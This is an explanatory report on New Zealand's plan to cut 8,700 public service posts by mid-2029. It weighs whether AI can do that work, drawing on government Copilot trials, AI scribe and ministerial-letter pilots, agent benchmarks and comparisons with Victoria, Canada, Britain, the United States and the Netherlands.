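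The Public Service Commission, whose head had told ministers that AI was part of the case for a deeper cut, also had little information about its own plans. On 21 May someone asked what AI it was considering for its own use in the next year, and whether this would reduce its workload or staff. The Public Service Commission (2026) replied on 19 June that the information did not exist because it had not yet decided how to carry out the reforms. The Public Service Commission (2026) gave the same reason on 6 July, when it answered a request about its timetable and the posts it might cut. Both replies concern only the Commission's own office.

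In a third reply, on 8 July, the Public Service Commission (2026) said that its digital unit, the Government Digital Delivery Agency, had given no advice on AI relating to the Budget announcement. Agencies were to weigh the benefits and risks of each use of AI, with no "single, system wide determination" of where it was suitable. That is a sensible way to introduce AI, but it makes it almost impossible to know in advance how many posts the technology will save across all departments. The unit was only seven weeks old when Willis spoke, and the person asking had narrowed the request to advice from its officials and the experts it had hired, so the reply does not cover advice from anyone else.

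Officials have withheld some documents that might show whether AI was the reason for the cuts. RNZ reported that a paper of 4 May, asking Cabinet to agree to 55,000 by mid-2029, covered how to manage the back-office cuts and carry out the changes. Most of it is redacted to keep advice confidential. It may be the same paper that the Treasury lists under 28 April, since 4 May was a Monday, when Cabinet usually meets. In the readable parts, officials called the milestones "ambitious" and warned of difficult trade-offs. Whaikaha also withheld a document about expected job losses, though it said that it had no breakdown by team, function or place. The withheld material could conceivably include a list of AI systems and the posts they would replace, but Goldsmith would have had every reason to mention such a list when Davidson asked him for one.

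The Treasury's release also shows that, after ministers had decided, the heads of the Treasury, the Commission and the prime minister's department sent 40 letters about the "transformation" to named officials, nearly all chief executives. They sent them on 19 May, the day of the speech. Willis and Goldsmith sent another 30 to the ministers responsible for each agency, including agencies exempt from the budget cuts, such as Corrections and Oranga Tamariki. The Treasury sent chief executives a message for Budget day on 28 May, and on 29 May a letter headed "Next steps for implementing FTE reductions". That heading is consistent with a plan that fixed the number of posts to cut but left open how to cut them.

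Roche confirmed that chief executives were working out how to meet the target after ministers had announced it. Following the announcement, he gave them a deadline to propose what the whole public service should look like, and told Interest.co.nz that he had asked them what they would build if they were redesigning it for an "AI-enabled world".

### The case that AI was a real reason

Roche's position deserves more weight than the union gave it, because he was making the argument before there was a target to defend. In the Public Service Commission's *State of the Public Service Te Kahu Tuatini 2025* (2025), he listed slow uptake of technologies such as AI among the main risks in how government works, along with the number of small agencies and their tendency to work separately. His August 2025 model was a response to those risks. When ministers announced fewer agencies and more AI in May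 2026, their chief adviser had therefore been designing that change for most of a year. AI appears in the papers in August 2025, three months before the first known staffing number, which is earlier than it should have appeared if it had been a last-minute cover for budget cuts.

He also had an argument for setting the target before the savings were certain. In his April letter he called 55,000 a "minimum", meaning the least that ministers should aim to cut, so that "the full impact and value of AI is captured". His reasoning seems to be that the government saves money from AI only if it also cuts departments' budgets. If a tool saves every adviser in a department four hours a week but the budget stays the same, managers will find other uses for those hours, some valuable and some not, and the number of posts won't change. A department that knows it will have fewer people in three years also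 has a strong reason to adopt tools it might otherwise leave for later.

The recent history of the public service gives this view some support. Two years of softer pressure had not shrunk the workforce, and Roche wrote that earlier attempts to identify programmes that could stop had met with "very limited success". On this view, the target should come before proof that AI can replace 8,700 people, because departments will never produce that proof unless they have to.

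The argument has two weaknesses. First, it would justify almost any number. A firm target of 60,000 would also have pushed departments to adopt AI, and would have put 5,000 fewer posts at risk if the technology fell short. So would the target officials advised, 55,000 by 2031, have encouraged adoption. Second, ministers needed some idea of how fast the tools would produce results to justify choosing the harder target, and RNZ found little modelling of that. Roche himself told Goldsmith that 55,000 would require ministers and chief executives to tolerate more risk.

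A target also removes the posts whether or not the tools work. Departments lose the money on a fixed timetable, so if a system is late they must still find the savings by stopping programmes, leaving vacancies open or letting queues grow. *The push for a smaller public service* (Allen, Boston and Macaulay, 2026), written for Victoria University of Wellington, described the government as "betting" that AI could help offset the job cuts. It called it far from certain that fewer jobs and more AI would give taxpayers better value. Ministers chose the number on grounds of money and proportion, and Roche then argued sincerely that AI could make it achievable. The union's accusation that ministers were gambling with public services fits these facts better than the one in its heading, that they were using AI as an excuse.

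### What the law requires of a redundancy

Whatever ministers' motives were, each department has to give lawful reasons when it dismisses someone. Under the Employment Relations Act 2000, a redundancy must have a genuine reason and the employer must act in good faith. Before making a decision likely to end people's jobs, an employer must give them the relevant information and a chance to comment, and must not mislead or deceive them. A worker who thinks a dismissal was unjustified can bring a claim called a personal grievance. The Employment Relations Authority or the Employment Court then considers whether a fair and reasonable employer could have done the same. If the worker wins, the remedies include lost wages, compensation and sometimes the job back.

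In *G.N. Hale & Son v Wellington Caretakers' Union*, reported in 1991, the Court of Appeal held that an employer may cut jobs to make a business more efficient even if it is in no financial trouble, and gave automation as an example. But the courts do examine whether the stated reason is well founded. In *Grace Team Accounting v Brake* (2014), the same court upheld a ruling against a firm that had made an accountant redundant after an honest mistake in its own financial figures. By that reasoning, a department that dismissed staff because AI would do their work could be in legal difficulty if it had never checked whether the system could do it, even if its managers sincerely believed it could.

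The department's legal position would be worse if it gave AI as the reason for the cuts while acting on another. That would mislead staff during consultation, which is itself a breach of good faith, and leave the department without a genuine reason for dismissing them.

The law is still unlikely to help the union much against the plan as a whole. Chief executives, not ministers, employ department staff, and a chief executive whose budget has fallen by 5% can truthfully give the smaller budget as the reason for job cuts. Whether Willis was sincere about AI in her speech would hardly matter. The law becomes useful to the union when a manager writes in a consultation document that a particular system will take over a team's work, because staff can then ask to see the evidence. Neither Oranga Tamariki nor Whaikaha had issued any such proposal over the Budget savings by 28 May. A department that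 shrinks by leaving vacancies unfilled dismisses nobody, so it does not have to give a reason.

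## How much of public servants' work can AI do?

If ministers were gambling on AI, their chances of success depend on how much of the departments' work it can take over by mid-2029. Several governments have given office staff an AI assistant and tried to measure the difference it made. Most tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, a chatbot built into Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams. It drafts text, summarises documents and takes meeting minutes.

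### Trials in government offices

The largest trial was British. From October to December 2024, 20,000 staff in 12 organisations had Copilot, and users estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day, according to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025). The estimate comes from a survey towards the end of the trial, not from timing their work. The 7,115 respondents chose a range, from less than five minutes a day to more than an hour. The analysts used the midpoint of each range and counted anything over an hour as 60 minutes, which could make the average too low. But nearly two-thirds of the licence holders did not answer, and those who did seem to have been keener than the rest. Only 2% of respondents never used Copilot, while about a fifth of all licence holders did not use it in a typical month.

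One of the 12 organisations, the Department for Business and Trade, studied its own 1,000 licence holders more closely. For *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), 300 of them kept a diary for a week, noting how long each task took with Copilot and guessing how long it would have taken without it. The analysts then counted the time as a loss if a user had thrown the result away or had done the task only because Copilot was there. This correction cut the average saving from 1.6 hours to 0.8 on summarising research and from 2 hours to 0.6 on data analysis. Drafting a document was still 1.3 hours faster with Copilot, but scheduling meetings took longer.

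Multiplying the time saved on each task by the number of times users recorded it gives about two hours a week per person, or roughly 25 minutes a day. That is almost the same as the cross-government figure, though both are based on users' guesses.

The department also watched 11 people do short set tasks, six with Copilot and five without. The Copilot users summarised reports faster, in under 13 minutes compared with nearly 42, and more accurately. In Excel they were slower and made more mistakes. They finished their slides faster but scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, while those without Copilot scored 5. The groups were so small that one person with weak Excel skills could account for a result.

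The department found no robust evidence that the saved time had made it more productive, and colleagues without Copilot had noticed no improvement. This gives the union only limited support, because measuring productivity was not a main aim of the evaluation. The department collected little data on it and could easily have missed a real gain.

The best-designed of the British studies, the Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (January 2026), compared 1,716 staff who had Copilot with 2,535 who did not, adjusting for their grade, type of job and attitude to AI. It estimated a saving of 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks. The licences had gone to volunteers and people nominated by colleagues, so the adjustment may not have removed all the difference between keen and reluctant staff. The study also relied on what people reported. It put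 the saving on searching for information alone at 26 minutes, so the 19 minutes may be an average across the tasks rather than their total.

That department gave Copilot only to head-office staff, not to those in its Jobcentres. A large New Zealand agency that tried more than 300 licences in 2024 also left out customer-facing staff, according to *Real-World Benefits of Generative AI in the New Zealand public sector* (2024), a vendor's case study. There is therefore less evidence on front-line work, although front-line staff in the cross-government trial were among the most satisfied users.

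In some trials, AI saved public servants close to an hour a day. More than 1,000 technical staff in the British government saved an average of 56 minutes a day with AI coding assistants, according to Civil Service World's *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official*, which also mentioned possible optimism bias. Australian public servants reported saving an hour a day in a trial that gave Copilot to 7,600 staff in the first half of 2024, according to Global Government Forum's *Australian government workers save an hour a day* (2024). But the Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluation findings* show that only one in three used it daily, so an hour a day is unlikely to be the average for everyone who had it.

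The Australian Treasury took part in the same government-wide trial but evaluated its own results. Information Age reported that the 218 participants used Copilot less than expected over 14 weeks. According to iTnews' *Treasury M365 Copilot review estimates 13-minute efficiency gain*, 92% had expected to spend less time on low-value tasks, and 62% reported saving time. The Australian Treasury's *Evaluation of a trial of generative artificial intelligence (Copilot)* (2025) did not measure how much time they saved, but it calculated that a mid-level official would cover the cost of the licence by moving about 13 minutes a week from low-value to high-value work. A department can therefore justify buying Copilot with time savings far too small to replace any staff.

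### From minutes to posts

The plan removes 8,700 of 63,700 posts, or 13.7%. For the remaining 55,000 people to do the same work, AI would have to save 13.7% of the time that the full workforce now spends on it. That is about 61 minutes per person in a 7.5-hour working day. The same calculation in reverse converts the time saved in each trial into a number of posts, assuming every core public servant saved that much.

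| Saving per person per day | Equivalent in posts |
|---|---|
| 19 minutes (Department for Work and Pensions) | about 2,700 |
| 26 minutes (Government Digital Service) | about 3,700 |
| 60 minutes (Australian trial, 2024) | about 8,500 |
| 61 minutes | 8,700, the planned cut |

By coincidence, departments would also have lost roughly 3,700 posts under the 60,000 target that preceded Goldsmith's 55,000. Taken at face value, the larger British trial would support that milder plan, and only the Australian result comes close to supporting the plan Willis announced.

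Even that is generous, because it depends on prison officers saving as much time as policy advisers. If all the savings had to come from the roughly 34,000 back-office posts, each person there would need to save about 115 minutes a day, far more than the average in any of the trials.

Saving hours also doesn't necessarily let an employer cut posts. Workplace Journal's *Government AI trial cuts nearly two weeks of admin time per year* described the British result as equal to giving 1,130 people a full year back. The arithmetic is right, but the time is spread across 20,000 people. At 26 minutes each, it takes about 17 people to free one working day. Their manager can leave the next vacancy unfilled if all 17 do interchangeable work in the same office, but not if they are a lawyer, a payroll clerk, an inspector and 14 other specialists, because the others can't use their spare 26 minutes to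 do a departing lawyer's job.

In the Department for Work and Pensions, 89% of staff who reported how they used the time they saved put it into other work, such as projects they would otherwise not have reached. That may benefit the public, but it doesn't reduce the salary bill. Roche's remedy, a smaller budget, gives managers a reason to look for spare time, but one specialist still can't use spare minutes to do another's job.

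The amount of work may also change. In October 2026 New Zealand's Chief Ombudsman, John Allen, said that ministers and agencies had reported a significant increase in people using AI to write information requests. Central government agencies, excluding the police and defence, had completed more than 87,000 requests in the previous financial year, according to the Office of the Ombudsman's *Ombudsman's office releases new guidance on official information* (2026). Allen thought AI could also help officials write first drafts of their replies. It is unclear whether the two effects will cancel out, but the public's use of AI grows without any decision by ministers, and officials have to answer the requests they receive.

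The calculation changes when a system does a whole task. Suppose ten people process applications, and a system completes half of them, each of which a person can then check in a tenth of the usual time. The work falls by 45%, enough for four of the ten posts. Because the saving is all in one team and one kind of work, the manager can use it to cut posts. In practice the system would probably take the easy applications and leave the slow ones, which would make the saving smaller. Still, a department hoping to cut posts has a better chance with a few jobs that a machine can nearly finish than with a tool that helps everybody a little.

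### Two trials that looked at finished work

Ten clinicians in Hawke's Bay took part in the first pilot of Willis's example, the AI scribe for emergency departments. Over two months of using it, they saw an average of one extra patient per shift, according to McBeth's *AI tool boosts ED productivity in Hawke's Bay* (2025). Some of the junior doctors and nurse practitioners saw three or four more. An assessment that also covered Whanganui found that after-hours paperwork fell by 81%, according to RNZ's *AI scribe cuts after-hours admin in hospital EDs, trial finds* (2025).

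Seeing an extra patient is better evidence than a guess about minutes saved, but the pilot was small, and the company that installs the tool in New Zealand supported the pilot. Another much-repeated figure, a fall from 17 minutes of note-taking per patient to four, comes from the tool's maker, according to the Otago Daily Times' *AI scribe tool rolled out to EDs*. Some clinicians wanted better evaluation before the national rollout, RNZ (2025) reported. Every emergency department now has the scribe, and at Middlemore in Auckland 80% of surveyed staff said it improved productivity or efficiency, according to figures the health minister gave RNZ.

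Results from abroad make the New Zealand ones more believable. A similar tool at St George's, a London hospital, halved the time emergency clinicians spent on paperwork and saved each of them 47 minutes, about enough to see one more patient per shift. All of these hospitals used the time to treat more people, and no one has suggested that Hawke's Bay could now manage with fewer doctors.

A trial inside one of the departments is more relevant to the plan. *MBIE abandons AI policy in same month AI expansion recommended* (Pennington, 2026) reports that the business ministry, MBIE, tested Copilot in March 2026 for drafting ministers' replies to letters from the public. The ministry worked with researchers at Victoria University of Wellington, who tried three ways of instructing Copilot on 30 cases and chose the best. Seven people then used it to answer letters of varying difficulty. Four of them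 could give Copilot background material, such as earlier replies and policy documents, while the other three had none. Experts and managers marked the drafts out of 30.

Templer and Jackson report in *Assessing the use of CoPilot to enhance Ministerial processes* that people with background material averaged 28 on simple letters, while those without it averaged 18. On difficult letters, the averages were 24 and 23. Every simple or moderate draft written with the material was ready for sign-off, but the difficult ones needed a person's guidance. Copilot was good at a sympathetic tone but "less good at saying 'no'".

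The trial involved only seven people, and the researchers themselves describe the claim that drafting became four to ten times faster as anecdotal. The trial is important because they propose reorganising the work. Correspondence staff who don't know the subject would draft each letter with Copilot and a specialist would only check it, so far fewer people would handle each one. The office surveys contain nothing like this. Goldsmith could have mentioned the proposal in May, when Davidson asked him which roles AI would replace.

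The ministry was extending the method to more teams and planned to start testing AI agents on the whole process in November 2026. The scores don't measure the loss of learning when AI drafts replies. Staff told the researchers that analysts learn a subject by writing them, and an analyst who has never learned it will be a poor judge of the AI's draft.

### How far the newer systems have moved

The British and Australian trials ended between mid-2024 and March 2025, so the tools they tested are now well out of date, and perhaps weren't good even for their time. The forecaster Jarvis (2026), in *NZ Public Sector Use of LLMs*, called Copilot "generally terrible", though somewhat improved in recent months. Jarvis argued that Copilot shapes what officials think AI can do because it dominates government use. The criticism of Copilot is one speaker's opinion, but it fits the mixed results in Excel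 and PowerPoint.

The main change since then is the rise of agents. Agents carry out a task in many steps, using software and correcting their own mistakes, whereas the Copilot of 2024 mostly answered one request at a time. By late 2026 they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. New Zealand agencies have begun to use agents, which were among the most common kinds of AI in the Government Digital Delivery Agency's *cross-agency survey of use cases for artificial intelligence (AI)*. The survey counted 545 uses of AI, 167 of them in operation.

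Progress outside software has also been fast. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) built the *Remote Labor Index* from freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, in fields such as architecture, video animation and data analysis. An AI agent gets the same brief and files the professional got, and its score is the share of projects on which judges find its work at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

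This is the strongest evidence on the ministers' side, because the index tests whole jobs. A department planning for 2029 would be unwise to assume that AI will save it only 26 minutes a day, or to read the 41.3% figure as the share of public servants' work that an agent can do.

A freelance project starts with a written brief and ends with a file that the client can inspect and reject. A benefit caseworker starts with a form that may be incomplete or untrue and has to find out what is missing, often by talking to someone upset or unwell. The agent also fell short on nearly six projects in ten. A client will notice a bad animation, but a wrongly refused benefit looks much like a rightly refused one until somebody checks the case or the claimant appeals. If a department has to recheck every case in full to find the errors, it saves little.

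Inspection differs more obviously, because somebody has to open the container or walk the site. An agent could choose which containers to open and write up the findings. Policy advice usually has no finished example to compare the result with. A minister wants to know what will work, who will object and what it will cost, and may not learn for years whether the advice was good. An agent can write a competent paper on the options in minutes. It is much harder to test whether ministers who rely on such papers make better or worse decisions, and the Remote Labor Index doesn't measure this.

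### Which public service jobs are most exposed?

Researchers call a job "exposed" if AI could do or speed up many of its tasks. Exposure is a poor predictor of job losses because it covers both helping a worker and replacing one. Computer Weekly reported an estimate by the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, that AI could help with up to 41% of public sector tasks. The similarity between this figure and Claude's score is a coincidence.

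*Generative AI and Jobs* (Gmyrek, Berg and Bescond, 2023), a study for the International Labour Organization, used an AI model to rate how exposed the tasks in each occupation are to AI. It classed 24% of clerical tasks as highly exposed and another 58% as moderately exposed. In every other broad group of occupations, at most 4% of tasks were highly exposed. These ratings were based on the AI of 2023, and the gap between clerical and professional work has probably narrowed since, because newer systems are much better at professional tasks.

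Together with the trials, these studies give a rough ranking of core public service work by how much of it AI can do. Routine office work comes first, including minutes, summaries, standard letters, document searches, and much of payroll and personnel processing. AI can already do a large part of this work, with a person checking it. Business and Trade staff also thought Copilot best suited to jobs with a lot of administration or paperwork, such as personnel, communications and commercial work.

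Software work is close behind, and may now be ahead. British coders reported saving 56 minutes a day with assistants that suggested code, whereas agents now write and test whole programs. But the plan requires departments to replace their payroll and case-management systems, so they will need more software work done over the next three years. AI could speed up that changeover while the number of staff stays the same.

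Policy, legal and analytical work falls in the middle, and the old trials are least reliable as a guide to it. British policy and legal staff found Copilot of little use because it missed nuance and they needed every word to be right. Current systems are far better at long and difficult reasoning, but they don't bear responsibility for the advice, and they lack the working relationships that tell an adviser what another department will accept. The Commission's "information professionals" alone hold roughly 9,500 posts, or 15% of the workforce. That is more than the entire planned cut, so a tool that replaced a third of their work would account for over a third of the cut.

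The share of casework that AI can do is harder to estimate. Software can check a simple application against income records, as Luxon suggested for house buyers, and an AI agent can assemble the file for a complicated one. How far a department should let AI decide cases depends partly on people's rights. Even if staff still make every decision, saved hours can most easily become job cuts in places like benefit and tax offices, where large teams do similar work.

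AI can do the least in jobs that must be done in person. It can reduce the time a prison officer spends writing incident reports or a social worker spends writing case notes, as the scribe does for doctors, but it can't supervise a prison wing or visit a family. Corrections alone has about one in six core public service jobs.

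## Has any other government replaced staff with AI?

The PSA (2026) repeated in a release on 15 October that no country has evidence that AI can replace public servants on the scale of New Zealand's plan. Many governments have announced job cuts and mentioned AI in the same speech, but that shows only that ministers hope AI will help. A few have stated how many posts they expect technology to make unnecessary, a forecast that others can check later. To prove the union wrong, a government would have to cut the posts, have AI do the work, and show that the service was as good as before.

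New Zealand consultant Rodina (2026) attempted a short survey of other countries in the post *Replacing jobs with AI. Does it work?*, looking for one that had cut staff, relied on AI and benefited. Rodina found none and asked readers to suggest some. The post gives no references, and Rodina's firm sells advice on technology projects to government agencies, so the post's figures are weak evidence on their own.

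### Victoria's 197 posts

In early 2025 the treasurer of Victoria, an Australian state with more people than New Zealand, asked Helen Silver, a former senior official, to find savings and reduce the public service towards its pre-pandemic share of employment. Silver (2025), in *Independent Review of the Victorian Public Service*, recommended removing 2,068 posts. Unlike Willis, she gave a breakdown of where the posts would come from.

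| Source of the cut | Posts | Savings over four years (A$ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Measures already in the 2025/26 state budget | 619 | 2,762 |
| Closing and merging public bodies | 536 | 427 |
| Changes to particular programmes and services | 384 | 1,214 |
| Fewer executives and senior specialists | 332 | 484 |
| Digital systems and AI | 197 | 94 |
| Total | 2,068 | 4,981 |

Technology accounts for 9.5% of the posts and less than 2% of the money. Silver's figure of 197 posts covers several changes, not just AI. She wanted shared systems for permits and grants, fewer call centres, and common software in place of more than 50 separate personnel, finance and purchasing systems. She also recommended a central AI team to train staff and test tools on jobs such as summarising case files, but did not estimate how many posts those tools would save.

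At the same share, technology would account for about 830 of the 8,700 posts in New Zealand. Ministers could fairly reply that Silver wrote in mid-2025, before AI agents were as capable as they are now, and that her total includes types of public bodies that the New Zealand plan leaves out. But they have no figure of their own. McGregor (2026), in *The government is betting on AI. Has it done the maths?*, reported that Goldsmith had not seen a cost-benefit analysis for replacing employees with AI.

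Silver's timetable is a bigger problem for the ministers than her total. She wanted departments to move to shared office systems over eight years, with the more advanced automation and AI coming in years six to ten. She expected the benefits to reach about A$800 million by the tenth year, compared with A$94 million over the first four. She wrote that such reforms fail when governments take the savings "too early", before simplifying and automating the work. Victoria had learned this from an earlier attempt, in which officials set up the new systems differently for every department. New Zealand's departments have to replace similar systems while losing funding each year from 2026/27.

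Silver did agree with Willis that digital systems would save money and that AI could make public servants more productive, but her forecast is still untested. According to *Victorian Government Response to the Independent Review of the Victorian Public Service* (2025), a summary by the lobbying firm Hawker Britton, the state government agreed in December 2025 to remove 332 senior roles and up to 1,000 jobs across the service, but supported the recommendations on AI and digital systems only "in principle".

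### Canada has cut the most posts under a comparable plan

In November 2025, Canada's finance minister, François-Philippe Champagne, announced a Budget with plans to shrink the public service and create an office to lead AI adoption. Global Government Forum's *Canada Budget sets out plans to modernise government* (2025) reports that the savings were to come from restructuring, merging internal services and shrinking programmes. Champagne did not attribute a specific number of job cuts to AI.

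The Canadian government wants to reduce its federal workforce from roughly 368,000 in 2023/24 to about 330,000. It had made more than half of that reduction by the end of March 2026, when it had 345,282 employees. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the minister responsible, attributes the fall to earlier spending cuts, expired funding and people leaving, and does not mention AI. Officials expected the current spending review to remove another 16,000 posts by 2028/29, through early retirement and voluntary departures where possible.

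Canada's government reduced its staff by more than 22,000 in two years, mostly without claiming that AI had taken over their work. This is not evidence that AI made the reduction possible.

The Canadian unions' complaints resemble the PSA's. PSAC's *National Public Service Week* said that more than 24,000 workers had received notice that they might lose their jobs. On 4 June 2026, the day of the PSA's statement, PIPSC, a union of government professionals, responded to Canada's new AI strategy in *“AI for all” holds little for public sector workers* (2026). It warned that without enforceable protections, employers could use AI to cut jobs. Like Fitzsimons, it was warning about what might happen.

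### The United Kingdom and the United States

In March 2025 Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, said that AI could replace officials' work where it reached a similar standard, according to the FDA, a union for senior civil servants. A few months later, departments agreed to cut their administration budgets by 16% by 2029/30. The Institute for Government, a think tank, estimated that this could require about 40,000 job cuts (Markson, 2026, *SR25 admin efficiency savings could require 40,000 job cuts, think tank estimates*). The institute based that figure on the budgets, and the government has not said how many of the jobs AI would replace. According to Rodina's figures, the civil service had grown by 1.2% by December 2025.

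Starmer's successor, Andy Burnham, also wants a smaller civil service, according to Civil Service World's *Civil service ‘must become smaller and more strategic’, Burnham says* (2026). By July 2026 the Department for Business and Trade, which had found no robust evidence that Copilot made it more productive, was carrying out what it called an "AI-enabled" restructure. Civil Service World's *Technology cannot replace trust* (2026) argued that such reform should involve staff instead of being imposed on them.

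Britain has an accounting rule that could help settle the question. In HM Treasury's *2025-26 departmental efficiency and savings performance* (2026), a department may count an "efficiency" only if it spends less for at least the same output, or produces more for the same money. Money saved by dropping a programme goes in a separate column. Departments reported £9.2 billion of efficiencies for the year, more than two-thirds of it in health. If the Treasury had shown how much of this came from AI, it would have provided the kind of evidence the union says does not exist. But The Straits Times' *Can AI replace government jobs?* (2026), a Bloomberg report, found that AI got only scattered mentions and "no price tag". The Institute for Government has separately asked ministers to show where the savings came from, in *The government should back up its impressive savings and efficiencies figures*.

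The United States has made much larger cuts. About 300,000 federal employees left in 2025, after Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency set out to shrink the workforce. Rodina puts the net fall at 271,000, or 9%, and describes it as the same bet on AI that New Zealand is making. But neither account gives a figure for how many of those people AI replaced, and buying AI tools after losing staff doesn't show that the tools do the work those staff did.

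For the same reason, the union can't use the American cuts as proof that AI failed. Rodina reports that agencies rehired about 25,000 people and filled some of the gaps with contractors, who were paid far more than employees. But courts ordered some of the reinstatements, so the rehiring doesn't necessarily mean that agencies found they needed those people. Rodina also points out that federal spending rose, but this is weak evidence about the job cuts because salaries are a small part of the federal budget. The American experience is better evidence of the dangers of cutting quickly. The tax agency, for example, lost most of its senior technology managers while trying to modernise its systems.

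### The Dutch plan

The closest match to New Zealand's plan is a Dutch one. On 26 October 2026, eleven days after the union repeated its claim, the Dutch government announced that it would cut 25,000 civil service jobs to save €3.5 billion a year from 2035. The cut is about 15%, compared with 13.7% in New Zealand. Both governments had previously added staff, and Dutch government headcount rose by 41% between 2018 and 2025.

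The Dutch ministers also chose the number of jobs to cut before working out what AI would do. They will present their AI plans in early 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Dutch government plans to cut 25,000 jobs in AI-led overhaul* (2026). The announcement shows that New Zealand is not the only country with such a plan, but it adds no evidence that such plans will work.

Marieke Blom, chief economist at the bank ING, doubted that the Dutch would meet their target, because past cuts had led to more hiring. She also expected AI to create work for governments as people used it to file complaints. The Straits Times reported that researchers including Chris Schmitz of the Hertie School in Berlin have documented 84 cases in 11 countries of AI-assisted surges in complaints, court claims and other requests. New Zealand's Ombudsman has noticed the same trend in information requests. A fair test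 of whether AI has replaced staff would therefore have to count the work it creates as well as the work it removes.

### The nearest thing to a counter-example

The best candidate is Canada's Translation Bureau, which translates federal documents between English and French. A five-year plan would remove 339 posts, nearly a quarter of the bureau, by not replacing people who leave, according to *Canadian government undermines French language with reckless Translation Bureau cuts* (2025), a release from the translators' union, CAPE.

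AI was one of the causes. Elliot Lake Today, citing the plan, reported that departments had started to use free online tools or buy their own AI translation software. The number of words the bureau handled fell by 1.3% in 2022/23 and 7.8% in 2023/24, and it expected further falls of 9.4% and 2.4% over the next two years. The total fall would be nearly 20%, slightly less than the cut in posts. The bureau also blamed the fall on government spending cuts, an election and increases in its own prices.

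The bureau launched its own AI translator, GCtranslate, as a prototype in September 2025, six months after the union attacked the job cuts. It was testing the tool in six departments and agencies, according to Capital Current, and Parks Canada's *Discover GCtranslate* (2026) announced the tool's official rollout to the agency's staff. The union expects quality to fall as fewer translators work faster, and an expert quoted by Capital Current thought accuracy would be at risk without human supervision. To test these predictions, the bureau would need to compare errors in its translations before and after the cut, and no such comparison has been found. If one showed that quality had held up, the bureau would be a real example of AI replacing a large share of a skilled public workforce, though the cut involves only 339 posts, about 4% of the New Zealand total.

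Evidence from welfare offices gives the ministers less support for job cuts. Rodina describes a Swedish municipality that automated repeat welfare applications but kept its caseworkers, moving them to face-to-face work. Public satisfaction then rose. Estonia, often held up as a model of digital government, improved its services while public employment stayed flat. France has given all its public servants an AI assistant and said that it will not accept AI that replaces them. The PSA says Singapore, which Luxon had praised, also uses AI to improve services without reducing headcount, though the union gave no figures.

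A more useful precedent is New Zealand's own Inland Revenue, which employed substantially fewer people after it replaced its main tax system in a programme that ended in 2022. The change took several years and used conventional software, so it doesn't disprove a claim about AI, but it does show that a department can automate routine work and then manage with fewer staff. The ministers' plan relies on digitisation as well as AI, so part of their case could hold even if the union's claim is entirely true.

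### Does the claim hold?

The union said in May that no government has replaced workers at this scale with AI. Its other national secretary, Duane Leo, said on 25 June that there was "no evidence that any country has used AI" in this way. Both claims hold. None of the governments described here has cut thousands of posts, shown that AI took over the work, and also measured the service afterwards.

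The June and October wording, that no country has evidence that AI *can* do this, is true only if "evidence" means results from a working public service. Other kinds of evidence exist, including the ministerial letters trial at New Zealand's business ministry and the rapid improvement of AI agents on freelance projects. There are also forecasts. In 2024 the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank set up by the former British prime minister, estimated that AI could save a fifth of public sector workers' time, more than New Zealand's plan needs. Critics objected that the institute had used AI for the analysis. None of this shows that a government can remove one post in seven and keep its services going, but Fitzsimons would have been safer saying that nobody has yet done it.

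The lack of an example is only weak evidence that agents cannot replace staff, because there has been little time for one to appear. A department that started replacing staff with agents in early 2026 would not yet have a full year of results, so even if the agents did the work well, there would probably be no published proof by December 2026. Some governments have also chosen not to try. The lack of an example is stronger evidence about the older office assistants, which governments have had since 2024. Several of those governments badly wanted savings, but none of the ones described here has said the assistants replaced a large number of staff.

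Ministers also have reason to be careful, because the tools are too new for anyone to know whether they will succeed, but Willis has already fixed the size and date of the cut. New Zealand's departments have about three years to make it. The Dutch have allowed about nine for a slightly larger cut, which gives them time to change course if the technology disappoints.

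## Was the public service equipped to use AI?

If departments are to manage with 8,700 fewer posts by mid-2029, somebody must first choose the AI systems, connect them to departments' records and show staff how to use them. Fitzsimons said in June that ministers were "gutting IT teams" who would do this work, and that the government had neither a proper roadmap for AI nor a trained workforce. She had good grounds for her point about training but offered little evidence about IT staff. In November, however, the Public Service Commission proposed cutting more than a quarter of the permanent roles in its own digital unit, the Government Digital Delivery Agency (GDDA).

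### How much AI were agencies using?

In the union's April 2025 survey, 45% of the members who responded used AI at work, according to the PSA. The NZ Herald reported that the 12% with training were a share of these users, not of all respondents. It also reported that 58% had not heard from their employer what information to keep out of public tools such as ChatGPT. That is arguably the more worrying figure, because pasting a claimant's file into a public chatbot gives it to a private company. Some members doubted that AI could deliver what ministers wanted, because government IT was old and underfunded.

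The government's staff census found less use of AI. According to the Public Service Commission, a third of participants had used it for work and 14% used it regularly. The PSA's *Public service census highlights low pay and high workloads* (2025) explains that the census ran in March 2025 and covered only departments and ministries, while the union also has members in councils and hospitals. People interested in AI were probably more likely to answer the union's survey, so the census is the better guide to the core public service. Among census participants, 88% were confident they could learn new digital skills, but only 42% thought their organisation used technology well to serve the public.

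Use has grown quickly since then. The government asks agencies each year to list their uses of AI, and the Department of Internal Affairs' *AI in the public sector* (2025) reports 108 uses in 2024, with 15 in operation, and 272 in 2025, with 55 in operation. By 2026 there were 545, with 167 in operation, although fewer organisations answered than in 2025. Based on the Government Digital Delivery Agency's figures, the average public service organisation went from about five uses to about ten.

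These counts don't measure how much work AI was doing, because a chatbot open to thousands of staff and a tool for one small team each count as one use. But Willis's complaint that the public service had been "scared of AI" describes early 2025 better than 2026. The Government Digital Delivery Agency's *2026 cross-agency AI survey* (2026) recorded the first significant fall in the obstacles agencies reported, although they still named staff skills, cost and security as the main ones.

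### Training and the roadmap

The union's training figure predates the government's main response. Judith Collins, Goldsmith's predecessor, announced two AI training programmes, including a three-part masterclass series, in Scoop's *AI Training To Boost Public Sector Productivity*. The government also offered a foundation course in which staff from participating agencies worked on an AI project based on a problem from their own workplace.

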